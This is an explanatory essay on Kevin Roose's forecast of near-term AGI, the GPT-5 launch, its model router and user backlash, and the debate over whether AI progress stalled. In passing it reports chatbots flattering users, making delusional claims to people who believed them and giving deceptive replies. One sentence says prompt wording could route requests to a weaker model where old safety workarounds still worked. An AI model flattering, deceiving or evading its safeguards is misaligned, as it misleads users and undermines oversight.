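# Kevin Roose on the GPT-5 launch and the claim that AI progress had stalled

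## Roose's case, before GPT-5, that powerful AI was near

Kevin Roose, an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI), spent a decade as a technology columnist at The New York Times. In March 2025 he argued there that AI systems able to do most human mental work were probably near and that society had barely begun to prepare. That August, OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released its GPT-5 models to a mixed reception, and many commentators took the launch as a sign that AI progress had stalled. A stall would weaken some parts of Roose's argument far more than others, because those parts depend more on fast progress.

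Roose was making a version of this case by 2022. *We need to talk about how good A.I. is getting* (Roose, 2022), published some months before ChatGPT existed, described a golden age of AI progress and urged readers to take its potential and risks seriously. In 2023, Roose published a conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine that set off a wide debate about AI safety. From 2022 to 2026, he hosted Hard Fork, a weekly Times podcast about technology, with Casey Newton, the founder and editor of the independent publication Platformer.

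On Hard Fork, both hosts disclosed interests that bear on what they said about AI companies. Roose's employer, the Times, was suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement, and Roose added the search company Perplexity to his disclosure once the Times had sued it as well. Newton's boyfriend, now his fiancé, has worked since January 2025 as a software engineer at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and makes the chatbot Claude, so Newton's household stood to gain if Anthropic did well. According to Platformer's *Ethics policy*, the couple share household expenses but otherwise keep separate finances, and the boyfriend does not act as a source.

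### AGI, pretraining and reasoning models

Roose used artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean a general-purpose AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute's critical account of how the industry uses the term, dates it to 1997, when it marked a contrast with the narrow, rule-based "expert systems" of the time. Definitions have multiplied since. The history *agi (disambiguation)* includes a 2008 proposal by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment, and an "employment test" from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, which requires a program to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. In *The AI backlash backlash*, the tech critic Max Read pointed to a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems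 capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

A system could meet one of these definitions years before it met another. Roose's definition also doesn't specify which tasks count, how well the system must do them, or how many it could fail and still meet the "almost all" standard.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, and most of what these models can do starts with pretraining. Developers take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and feed it text. At each point the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right token slightly more likely. Leif Weatherby's *Our Spreadsheet Overlords* (The Ideas Letter, May 2025) put the amount of text at 6 to 10 trillion tokens. For several years, companies improved their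 models mainly by scaling up pretraining, using bigger networks, more text and more computing power.

Reasoning models go through another stage of training. Developers give a pretrained model problems, often in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the final answer. The model writes out intermediate steps, and the training procedure strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. The finished model then works through a problem before it replies, which takes longer and costs more. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was the first well-known example. So by early 2025 developers had two ways to improve a model, and evidence of problems with one was not necessarily evidence of problems with the other.

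### The forecast

In a March 14, 2025, column headlined "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready," Roose predicted that one or more AI companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 but possibly as early as 2025.

This forecast is about announcements, so its outcome would be weak evidence of whether AGI existed. It could come true because a company claimed AGI for a system that fell well short of Roose's own definition, or fail because a company that met the definition declined to use the word. There were also commercial reasons to claim AGI early. Read said in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft let OpenAI leave the partnership once its board declared AGI.

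Roose expected people to argue over whether an announced AGI was real, but thought these arguments would mostly not matter because humans would be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence either way. That claim is much bigger than the forecast and harder to date. Read agreed that no clear line separates AGI from what comes before it, but concluded that journalists should drop the term. He told CJR that treating AGI as a threshold makes people imagine Dr. Frankenstein throwing a switch, when AI is already gradually entering business and politics. I think most readers of the column would agree with Read on this point, though dropping the term would not resolve Roose's worry about powerful systems.

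### Alarm among insiders

Roose gave three reasons for his view. The first was that the people closest to the technology tended to be the most worried about how fast it was improving. By contrast, he wrote, staff at the social media companies he had covered around 2010 were not warning of social chaos or testing whether their products could help people make bioweapons. He cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had written that systems pointing toward AGI were coming into view; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thought AGI was perhaps three to five years away; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expected systems much smarter than humans at almost everything within a year or two.

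The obvious objection is that these people sell AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had raised it a few days before the column appeared, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, a response to the Times columnist that also named Roose and Newton among those who thought AGI imminent. Marcus argued that companies need people to believe in imminent AGI because nothing else would justify their valuations, and that they had persuaded many officials who lacked the technical knowledge to judge. Read wrote that insiders had been whispering such things for years and no longer had much credibility on timelines.

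Roose granted in the column that executives could profit from exaggeration, but he answered that people without that stake were saying similar things. He cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. Their agreement helps his case, but less than it seems to. Hinton and Bengio can judge the technology for themselves, but Buchanan's view is harder to count as separate evidence if, as Marcus suspected, officials had taken their views from the companies. A reporter in San Francisco also meets people who moved there to build AGI far more often than people who thought it a poor bet. Weatherby joked in The Ideas Letter that Roose's reasons came down to living in San Francisco, which is unfair as a summary of the column but useful as a warning about whom he was hearing from.

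In a broader survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The AI Now Institute contrasted this figure with the industry's promises. The question was about method, though, not the dates Roose was forecasting. A researcher could doubt that scaling would suffice and still expect somebody to find the missing technique within a few years. The survey therefore undercuts any claim that experts in general thought current approaches would be enough, but it is much weaker evidence that the companies were wrong to be alarmed.

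Repeated missed dates would count against this argument, as would independent researchers moving their own estimates further away. The argument also depends indirectly on the pace of progress, because if the models stopped improving, the insiders' expectations would lose credibility, however sincerely they held them.

Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* makes a more personal attack, accusing him of boosting cryptocurrency before AI and of siding with whichever rich and powerful men he expects to win. Nobody can test the evidence in Roose's column with a theory about his motives. Read put the criticism more usefully to CJR, asking that someone who thinks AI will transform the world explain why cryptocurrency, about which the industry had made similar promises, did not.

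### Models that kept improving

Roose found the models themselves as persuasive as the experts. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, leading models struggled with arithmetic and often stated falsehoods with confidence, which is known as hallucination. By 2025 such mistakes were rarer, and companies were writing harder tests because the old ones had become too easy. Roose cited the 2024 AIME, a set of difficult competition math problems, on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the extra reasoning stage, scored 9 percent and o1 scored 74 percent. He also reported that programmers were handing much of their work to AI, and that a quarter of the current start-ups at the investment firm Y Combinator were using it to write nearly all their code.

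Marcus (2025) was looking at different evidence. In February of that year, he declared in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment. His case grew stronger later that month, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model developed under the name Orion. Press reports had said that Orion was meant to be GPT-5 and that it was late and disappointing, and Marcus judged the result a minor step at a very high price. He also cited Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which he said was 15 times the size of Grok 2 and which reviewers found underwhelming too.

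These observations and Roose's can both be true. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were evidence that more pretraining was improving models less than before, while the jump on the AIME came from the added reasoning stage. To refute Roose, Marcus needed to show that reasoning models had stalled too. He tried to do this by citing a test in which o1-mini, a small reasoning model, failed to multiply very long numbers reliably, something a calculator does without error. He thought this showed a failure to generalize, because the model had seen a great deal of arithmetic without learning a procedure that works for numbers of any length. He conceded in a footnote that o1 did better on the task than GPT-4o, which is roughly what Roose would have predicted.

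The multiplication test rested on an older argument. Marcus listed four abilities that AGI would need: applying abstractions to unfamiliar cases, reasoning with them reliably, keeping track of individuals and their properties, and understanding complex sentence structure and meaning. He had published the same list in a 2001 book and thought that nobody had found a principled solution to any of the four. He argued that AGI could arrive in two or three years only if all four were solved at once, and he put the chance of that at almost zero. The argument's weak point is its requirement that the solutions be principled. A model might become good enough at all four for most practical purposes without anyone having solved them in Marcus's sense, and under Roose's definition it would only have to get the tasks done.

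Weatherby called inferring intelligence from test scores "the performance fallacy." IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, DeepMind's AlphaGo later beat a leading Go player, and nobody now thinks either machine is intelligent. A model that scores 87 percent on a puzzle test is not 87 percent intelligent, and he doubted that the phrase meant anything. His argument challenges the word "intelligence" in AGI more than it challenges Roose's practical worry. Weatherby himself expected the technology to change all office work, and whether it is intelligent matters little to workers who lose their jobs to it. The objection is stronger if high scores don't carry over to ordinary work.

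Read thought they might be failing to, and that polish was hiding the failure. Klein had said that a report from Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, was at least as good as the median work of research teams he had worked with. But Read noted that a long, confident-sounding report is hard to check, and that the tool still had the flaws of earlier chatbots. In the same essay, he acknowledged that models had become much more reliable since 2022 and that people with no stake in AI were finding real uses for them. So by March 2025 even Read, a committed skeptic, accepted Roose's description of the previous two years. He disagreed with Roose about the next two, and saw signs that progress was already slowing.

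Of Roose's three arguments, this one depends most directly on the pace of AI progress. It would be weaker if new models barely improved on the old ones, or if the gains were limited to mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers.

### Preparing too much or too little

Roose's last argument was that overpreparing is better than underpreparing. Most of the advice he had heard for institutions was worth following anyway: modernizing energy infrastructure, strengthening cybersecurity, teaching students about AI, and writing rules against the most serious harms. He allowed that a shortage of energy or chips might hold back progress, or that AGI might need further breakthroughs. But he wrote that preparation should start now even if AGI came in 2036 instead of 2026.

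A little arithmetic, which is not in the column, shows how far this argument can do without fast progress. Let *C* be the cost of a measure, *B* the benefit it brings whether or not powerful AI arrives, *L* the loss it prevents if powerful AI does arrive, and *p* the probability of that happening in the period the planners care about. The measure is worth taking when

*B* + *pL* > *C*.

If *B* alone exceeds *C*, the measure is worth taking whatever *p* is, so a slowdown doesn't change the decision. This is plausibly true of better cybersecurity. But a measure that costs 10, returns 4 in any case and would prevent a loss of 60 is worth taking only if *p* is above one in ten, and slower progress could push *p* below that.

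Most of the critics' examples were of this more expensive kind. Marcus argued that export controls on chips and huge investments in data centers rested almost entirely on the assumption that AGI was near and that language models would get there. If language models were the wrong path, he said, the United States would be wasting resources on them while neglecting research into alternatives. The AI Now Institute complained that AGI was being used to shut down all other arguments. It cited Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had dismissed the effects of data centers on the climate, saying that people were not organized to solve climate change anyway.

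The political scientist Henry Farrell went further in *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, suggesting that expectations of AGI had helped to justify DOGE, the Trump administration's campaign to cut down federal agencies. When he told someone close to the project that it would damage the government's ability to act, the person replied, in Farrell's paraphrase, "so what? We'll have AGI by late 2026." One conversation with someone who had no formal role is weak evidence about why DOGE happened. But it is a fair example of how preparation can go wrong, because a government that expects machines to take over its work soon has less reason to maintain its institutions.

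Roose had considered one danger of overreaction, that early fears would lead to heavy-handed regulation, but thought it unlikely under an administration that wanted AI to move faster. That does not answer Marcus or Farrell, who feared what governments would do in AI's favor. Their criticism mostly doesn't apply to the measures Roose proposed, which are modest and sensible, but such modest measures hardly need a forecast of AGI to support them. The forecast matters mainly for justifying more demanding measures, and whether it does so depends a good deal on how likely AGI is and when it would arrive.

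Roose also wrote in the column that most people and institutions were unprepared for the AI systems that already existed, a claim that did not depend on further progress. He feared a repeat of social media, whose risks the public had recognized only once the platforms were too entrenched to change.

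## The GPT-5 launch and the complaints, as discussed on Hard Fork

OpenAI had been saving the name GPT-5 for a milestone for more than two years, though it released several notable models after GPT-4. GPT-4.5 had fallen short, and as late as June 2025 nothing else in development seemed good enough either, according to reporting by The Information that Newton recounted in Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive*. So when OpenAI used the name, people expected a lot.

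### From the briefing to the reversals

OpenAI briefed reporters, including Newton, in the week of the release. Altman called GPT-5 "a major upgrade" and "a significant step along the path to AGI," but he said it was not AGI because it did not keep learning after release, which he thought AGI should do. The launch was an obvious occasion for the kind of announcement Roose had forecast in March, but OpenAI did not make one.

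OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday, August 7. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) promised "a significant leap in intelligence" and likened using the model to chatting with a friend who had "PhD‑level intelligence." OpenAI wrote that with web search turned on, GPT-5's answers were about 45 percent less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. When GPT-5 reasoned first, its answers were about 80 percent less likely to contain one than those of o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. The two figures have different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show how much reasoning helped. In one chart in the launch presentation, the bar for a 50.0 percent deception rate was shorter than the bar for 47.4 percent. OpenAI later corrected its charts and apologized.

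OpenAI also made GPT-5 the default for everyone signed in to ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o, o3 and three other models. Early reviewers were mostly pleased. The programmer Simon Willison called it his new favorite model, though not a dramatic departure from earlier ones. Newton expected free users to notice many improvements to a familiar product, as if they had bought a new iPhone after a few years.

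Complaints filled Reddit's ChatGPT forum almost at once. Within days, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to restore GPT-4o, as Newport noted in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* On Sunday, August 10, Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back, let paying users send 3,000 requests a week to the reasoning model, and show people which model was answering them. Newton reported these changes in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, along with Altman's admission that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake. OpenAI also said it had fixed faults in the router, the part of ChatGPT that chose which model would answer.

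The following Thursday, Altman and two other executives had dinner with Newton and nine other reporters. "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout," Altman told them, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. OpenAI had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with an upgrade. Newton called the result the largest user backlash in the company's history.

Altman also said at the dinner that revenue from OpenAI's API, the service developers use to build its models into their own software, had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch. The increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-5 was simply a bad model, although curiosity and a low price could explain some of it. Developers using the API choose a model themselves, while the router now chose for most ChatGPT users.

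### How the router worked and failed

Many users thought GPT-5 was a single model. In ChatGPT it was a group of models, some fast and cheap and others slower and more expensive, as Goldman (2025) explained in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. A request went through roughly these steps:

1. The router assessed the request using the type of conversation, how complex the question was, whether the answer would need tools such as web search, and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this."
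2. It then sent the request either to the fast model, gpt-5-main, or to the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking.
3. If the user had reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of the chosen model answered instead.

Paying users could skip the first step by selecting GPT-5 Thinking from a menu. Subscribers to the most expensive individual plan could also choose GPT-5 Pro, which reasoned for even longer. OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and how often the answers were correct.

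There was a good case for automating the choice. Altman had told reporters that the old menu was a "very confusing mess," and a newcomer could hardly have guessed from the names how o3 differed from GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, estimated that more than 99 percent of free users had never used a reasoning model. The router would give many of them their first chance. It would also save OpenAI money, because the mini models cost less to run, and that made people suspicious. Newton assumed that platforms would push users to the cheapest option whenever they could.

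In his Platformer column, Newton quoted an example from Dan Shipper, the chief executive of the media company Every. Shipper would photograph a passage in a novel and ask GPT-5 to explain what was happening. The request looks easy because it is short and conversational and doesn't ask for careful work, so a router could reasonably send it to the fast model. Without reasoning, GPT-5 sometimes confidently described things that were not in the passage. Shipper got an accurate answer when he told it to "think longer," the sort of instruction the router treated as a sign of the user's intent.

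This is one person's report, and he didn't say how often the first answer was wrong. But it shows a weakness in the design. A reader who knows the novel will notice what was made up and ask again, while someone who has never read it may be satisfied. If that person then rates the answer highly, the router learns that the fast model was a good choice. OpenAI's measurements of correctness could offset this, but only for questions whose answers it could check.

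Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, made the same point using a ranking from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. GPT-5 ranked first at high reasoning effort, but at minimal effort it ranked below GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had just removed from ChatGPT. In a remark that Willison (2025) reposted on August 9, Mollick concluded that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, perhaps within one conversation.

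The ranking compares effort settings, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT users received the weaker answers. But it helps explain why the launch materials and the complaints differed so much. OpenAI had run its published evaluations at high effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

A simple calculation shows how much the routing alone could matter. Suppose the reasoning model answers a fraction *R* of hard questions correctly, the fast model answers a fraction *F*, and the router sends a fraction *s* of the hard questions to the reasoning model. The user then gets correct answers at a rate of

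*sR* + (1 − *s*)*F*.

To use invented figures, if the reasoning model answers 90 percent of hard questions correctly and the fast model answers 60 percent, a router that sends 80 percent of hard questions to the reasoning model gives the user 84 percent correct answers. A router that sends only 10 percent gives 63 percent. Someone who used to choose o3 by hand and got 80 percent right would drop to 63 percent with the second router, even though OpenAI's best model has improved.

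Something like this seems to have happened at launch, though OpenAI's admission that routing was "buggy" doesn't show how many requests went to the wrong model. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose lab studies routing, told Goldman he believed, but could not confirm, that the router also sometimes sent parts of one request to different models and combined contradictory answers. The router also created a security problem. *After 300 podcasts, is GPT-5 actually living up to the hype?* (Tannorella, 2025) quotes a podcast which reported that certain wording could steer a request to a weaker model, on which old tricks for getting around safety rules still worked.

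Routing may still have been a reasonable choice. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that a group of models is easier to improve because a company can replace one without retraining the rest. OpenAI said at launch that it planned to combine the fast and reasoning abilities in a single model in the near future.

### Broken routines and lost companions

A perfect router would not have satisfied everyone, because many people wanted GPT-4o itself. Ars Technica's *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* (2025) summed up their two reasons as broken workflows and lost AI friends.

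Some users had built their work around the old models. According to a post on the linguistics blog Language Log (2025), routines people had developed over a year with GPT-4o worked less well in GPT-5, which users were calling an "overworked secretary." Even when a new model is better, someone who has spent months adjusting instructions to how one model behaves, such as how long its answers run or how it lays out a table, has to start again when that behavior changes. Almost any replacement would have caused this extra work.

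The other group had lost something more like a companion. In one Reddit post, which received 10,000 upvotes, a user accused OpenAI of a bait and switch. The user wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human." Other users had treated their favorite models as therapists or romantic partners. Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology.

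OpenAI had changed the tone partly on purpose. Earlier in 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it then trained GPT-5 to flatter less. On prompts designed to draw out flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that such reductions can make users less satisfied. It thought its other improvements would make up for this, but they evidently did not for people who valued GPT-4o's warmth.

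There was a serious argument for OpenAI to change ChatGPT's tone. That same weekend, The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to people who appeared to believe them. The Times described a man whom ChatGPT had briefly convinced that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. Warmth is not the same as flattery, and most people who missed GPT-4o were presumably not deluded. Still, users may find it hard to tell support from mere agreement, and their satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a chatbot is good for them.

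Altman promised to make GPT-5 warmer, but "not as annoying to most users" as GPT-4o, and said that OpenAI needed to let people customize a model's personality more. GPT-5 had already launched with four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, but few people grieving for GPT-4o were likely to see any of them as a substitute.

It is uncertain how many such people there were. At the dinner, Altman said that "a very small percentage" of users were in "parasocial relationships", or one-sided emotional bonds, with a model. The technology analyst Benedict Evans also thought that a small but very loud group had brought GPT-4o back. Evans (2025) saw this as typical of a maturing product, whose earliest users dislike losing the controls. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so the 4,000 petitioners were about one in 175,000. But few people who dislike a change sign a petition,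 and even a tenth of one percent of ChatGPT's users would be 700,000 people. Andrew Sharp of Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, asked whether OpenAI had reversed course because of its usage data or because the complaints were loud, a question only OpenAI had the data to answer.

### Roose and Newton on the launch

Roose and Newton discussed GPT-5 in two consecutive episodes of their podcast, Hard Fork. The first, *GPT-5 Arrives, and We Try the New Alexa+* (2025), came out on August 8, the day after the release, and drew on the hosts' testing and the briefing with Altman. Its published description quotes one of the hosts, without saying which, as noting that Altman had called GPT-5 a major upgrade but had also said "we're not at A.G.I. yet." The hosts were underwhelmed by Amazon's new Alexa+ voice assistant, which they also tested that week, but the description includes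 no such verdict on GPT-5.

By August 15, the discussion had shifted from the model to its users. That week's Hard Fork episode covered the criticism, why it had surprised OpenAI, and what it suggested about the emotional relationships people were forming with chatbots. In a passage that Tannorella transcribed, one host says that "people really miss GPT-4o" and that its removal had upset them. The transcript does not identify the speaker, and the remark describes the backlash more than it gives an opinion about it.

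Neither episode's description includes a view from Roose on whether GPT-5 showed that AI progress was slowing. He also does not appear to have written a Times column about the launch. The first episode's reading list included a Times news story instead.

Newton's opinions are much clearer, because he set them out in his *Three big lessons* column, which was on the second episode's reading list. He had never felt attached to GPT-4o or o3, and found their writing formulaic. But he thought AI companies should give people at least several months' notice before withdrawing a model, unless there was a risk of catastrophic harm. He also thought they should let users choose a model, or at least tell them which one they were getting. His last lesson was that any change to a product with hundreds of millions of users is hard, as the makers of Google Docs had learned.

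The advice to give notice is sound for people whose work depends on a model, since notice gives them time to adapt. It would probably do less for people who were attached to one. Newton's column opens with a funeral that about 200 people held in San Francisco on August 2 for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had withdrawn. They held it even though Anthropic had announced the withdrawal two months before cutting off access.

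In his Platformer column, Newton treated the backlash as a sign of how much ChatGPT now mattered to people, rather than of technical failure. He suggested that OpenAI could almost take it as a badge of honor, because replacing the model had caused the kind of fury that changes to Facebook once did. On launch day, he had correctly predicted that GPT-5 would set off another round of claims that AI was hitting a wall.

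### Complaints as evidence about capability

Some users concluded from the bad rollout that AI progress had stalled. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025), a Bloomberg Government contributor who had built new workflows on ChatGPT and seen large productivity gains argued that the launch had revealed a performance plateau. The disruption gave this writer a good reason not to depend on a single supplier, but a much weaker reason to think that models had stopped improving, because a company can mishandle the release of a better model.

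The complaints about tone are the weakest evidence about capability, because a person can prefer talking to GPT-4o while agreeing that GPT-5 is better at mathematics. Dylan Freedman made a similar point in The Times, as quoted in The Week's *GPT-5*. He wrote that some of the unhappiness might be more emotional than technical, and that it was not clear the new version was worse.

Complaints about wrong answers are more relevant, but most of them leave out which model had answered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, found it often unclear whether people were reacting to the fast model, the reasoning model or the router. Usage limits and routing quality also changed within days, so two people who tried "GPT-5" a week apart might have been judging quite different products. Understanding AI, a newsletter whose author tested GPT-5 for a week, found it the most capable model he had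 used, but it had rough edges and fell short of the breakthrough that the name had led people to expect.

But OpenAI can't blame everything on the router. If it couldn't afford to give everyone the reasoning model, then for most people GPT-5 was in practice the fast model, whatever the best version could do. That matters for any forecast of how AI will affect ordinary work, including Roose's. The most informative complaints about the technology itself would have come from people who selected GPT-5 Thinking, gave it tasks they used to give o3, and got worse results.

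## The claim that GPT-5 showed AI progress slowing

In August 2025, commentators conflated three claims: that GPT-5 had fallen short of expectations, that larger pretraining runs were improving models less than before, and that AI progress as a whole was slowing or had stopped. The third, the plateau claim, is by far the hardest to establish.

Hardly anyone disputed that GPT-5 was a disappointment. Even Mowshowitz, who thought AI was improving rapidly, agreed that OpenAI had overhyped it and that the step up from GPT-4o and o3 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But disappointment depends on what people expected as well as on how good the model was. To show that pretraining was yielding smaller gains, someone would have to compare models that differ mainly in how much pretraining they had. One release from one company also can't show that AI progress had plateaued. That would take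 results for the best models of every company over several years, on tests hard enough to leave the newest models room to improve.

### The case for a plateau

The computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest case in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, which The New Yorker published the week after the launch. He started with a 2020 paper in which Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and others, then at OpenAI, reported that language models improved predictably as their size and training grew. GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to confirm this. Then Orion and Grok 3 fell short, even though xAI had pretrained Grok 3 on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The companies turned to post-training, which covers refinements made after pretraining, such as the reasoning stage behind o1 and o3.

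Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his analogy, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 was a sports car, and when the next car wasn't much faster, the engineers turned to tuning the cars they had. He granted that tuning is useful, but thought it would never turn a Camry into a Ferrari. The analogy fairly describes what the companies did, but Newport assumed that post-training had this limit. Nobody knew in 2025 how far it could take a model.

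He also described the relationship in the 2020 paper as a steep curve like a hockey stick, which gives the wrong idea of it. The paper related a model's loss *L*, its average error in predicting the next token, to the computing power *C* that went into training it, roughly as

*L* = *a* × *C*^(−0.05),

where *a* is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. That is a cut of 11 percent, and the next cut of 11 percent costs ten times as much again. So the law included shrinking returns per dollar from the start. Orion's poor reception doesn't show that the law broke down, since the press reports were about the model's quality and not its loss. It does suggest that each further cut in the loss was buying less that people noticed, and for a company deciding where to spend its money that is bad enough.

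Marcus pointed out that GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess and did worse than Grok 4, released the previous month, on a set of abstract visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. He and Newport both cited a new Arizona State University study that called step-by-step reasoning in these models "a brittle mirage" outside the kinds of problem they had trained on. Newport also cited an Apple paper in which reasoning models' performance fell to zero once puzzles passed a modest level of complexity. Marcus thought the Arizona State result fully vindicated the argument about generalization he had been making since 1998.

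If Marcus is right, this is a serious limit. But it can't explain a slowdown in 2025, because by his own account the limit was already there when GPT-3 and GPT-4 amazed people. He also used "a wall" more narrowly than most readers would, to mean real progress on some dimensions and none on others, and he accepted that GPT-5 might be a moderate improvement. His most relevant remark, made to Newport, was that he didn't hear many companies saying 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than 2024 models. That is at least about use rather than test scores, though it was an impression and not a survey.

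The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall." In the passages that Mowshowitz quoted, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, said that people had expected GPT-5 to offer something totally new, and it hadn't. The Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor praised its cost and speed, and the article described its performance as mid-tier across different tasks. These comments all concern one product. The article also quoted Altman as saying that chatbots were "not going to get much better," although he had added that the underlying models were still improving rapidly. Mowshowitz took him to mean that ordinary conversation leaves little room for improvement, which is plausible because a model that gets much better at mathematics won't suggest noticeably better recipes.

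The newspaper had also shortened a quotation from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, so that he seemed to play down AGI. According to *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the AI newsletter Obsolete's reply to the coverage, the missing sentence said that these technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly." The newspaper restored it after Brundage complained.

### Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4

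The main reply to the plateau claim was that people were using the wrong baseline. By August 2025, OpenAI had already released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and critics judged GPT-5 against o3, which was less than four months old. When GPT-4 came out, by contrast, most people had seen only GPT-3.5, whose technology was already about a year old when ChatGPT launched. Mowshowitz argued that o1 and o3 had already delivered much of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. He quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who thought models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, suggested that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by giving o3 the name GPT-5.

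Obsolete collected figures for the three generations:

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44% | 86% | a few points higher |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | – | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |
| Composite of leading benchmarks | – | 25 | 69 |
| METR's 50 percent time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

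A New Scientist writer cited MMLU and HumanEval as evidence of a slowdown, but neither test could have shown anything else. GPT-4 beat GPT-3 by 42 points on MMLU, leaving later models only 14 points to gain. On HumanEval, GPT-5 cut the failure rate from 33 percent to under 7 percent, which looks like a smaller step only because scores stop at 100. SWE-bench Verified had far more room for improvement, and the change there is very large. Scores on it also depend on the software around the model. OpenAI reported 74.9 percent for GPT-5, using its own setup and 477 of the tasks.

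GPT-5's improvement over o3 was smaller and of a different kind. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 did better than o3 while producing 50 to 80 percent fewer tokens. When testers removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the share of deceptive replies fell from 4.8 percent for o3 to 2.1 percent for GPT-5 with reasoning. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, but even if they are accurate, someone trying a few favorite questions on launch day would hardly have noticed the improvements.

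Transformer also argued that GPT-5 was not significantly bigger than its predecessors, so nobody should have expected a leap. Altman said something similar in a remark that Mowshowitz quoted, explaining that OpenAI could have made another giant model but didn't have enough chips to serve many of the people who would want to use it, so it tried to make a good model that was cheap to run. If so, GPT-5 wasn't a test of larger pretraining.

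This reply answers the plateau claim better than the claim about pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed with Newport about pretraining. He thought GPT-5 probably had no substantially better pretrained model behind it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he took this as some evidence that OpenAI itself expected less from pretraining than from reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models.

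### METR's time horizon

Both newsletters relied heavily on the last row of the table. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which number over a hundred and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times. The model then makes six attempts at each task, a program scores them, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve for the probability *p* that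 the model succeeds on a task of length *t*. The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is shorter, at *h* / 4^(1/*b*).

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes therefore doesn't mean it could do any two-hour job half the time. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be faster.

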